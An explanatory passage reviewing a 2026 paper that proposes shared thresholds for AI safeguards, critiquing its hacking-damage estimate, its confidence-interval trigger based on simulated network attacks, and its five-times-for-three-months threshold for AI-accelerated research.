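Index makers usually just pick a threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to derive minimum thresholds at which every AI company would have to add safeguards. For hacking, it multiplies the number of attacks per year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracts the damage that would happen without AI. Its central estimate for a publicly available model with the skills of Claude Mythos Preview is $67.9 billion of extra damage a year. Keeping this below $1 billion, a figure the paper takes from California's AI safety law, would mean cutting exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

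This threshold comes with reasons, unlike the 100 at the top of an index, and a critic can dispute each factor separately. But Anterola and colleagues set most of the factors by their own judgement. Their starting figure for global cybercrime is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the 1.5% varies from 0.7% to 7%, although public access stays above the $1 billion line.

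Anterola and colleagues propose requiring extra safeguards once a model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. This trigger doesn't use the dollar estimate. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. To prevent one lucky run from setting off the trigger, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they specify, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so the result depends on how many runs the testers do. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would set off the trigger in 40% of ten-run tests and 79% of thirty-run tests.

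They found no usable threshold for biological weapons. There is almost no record of sophisticated modern attacks, so nobody can check the estimates against events.

For AI that speeds up AI research, they measure the pace of progress instead of expected harm. Their threshold is progress at five times a fixed past rate for at least three months. They fix the past rate because a baseline that kept updating would rise along with a steady acceleration and hide it. Using Anthropic's index, they estimate that progress up to Mythos Preview ran at 2.66 times the past rate, well short of the threshold.

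They chose five times for three months partly because it yields as much extra progress as Anthropic's own standard of twice the rate for a year. Both come to 12 months, since $(5-1)\times 3 = (2-1)\times 12 = 12$. But a company that advanced at a steady two times the old rate could meet Anthropic's standard after a year and never set off the shared trigger. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was 1.9 times the old rate.
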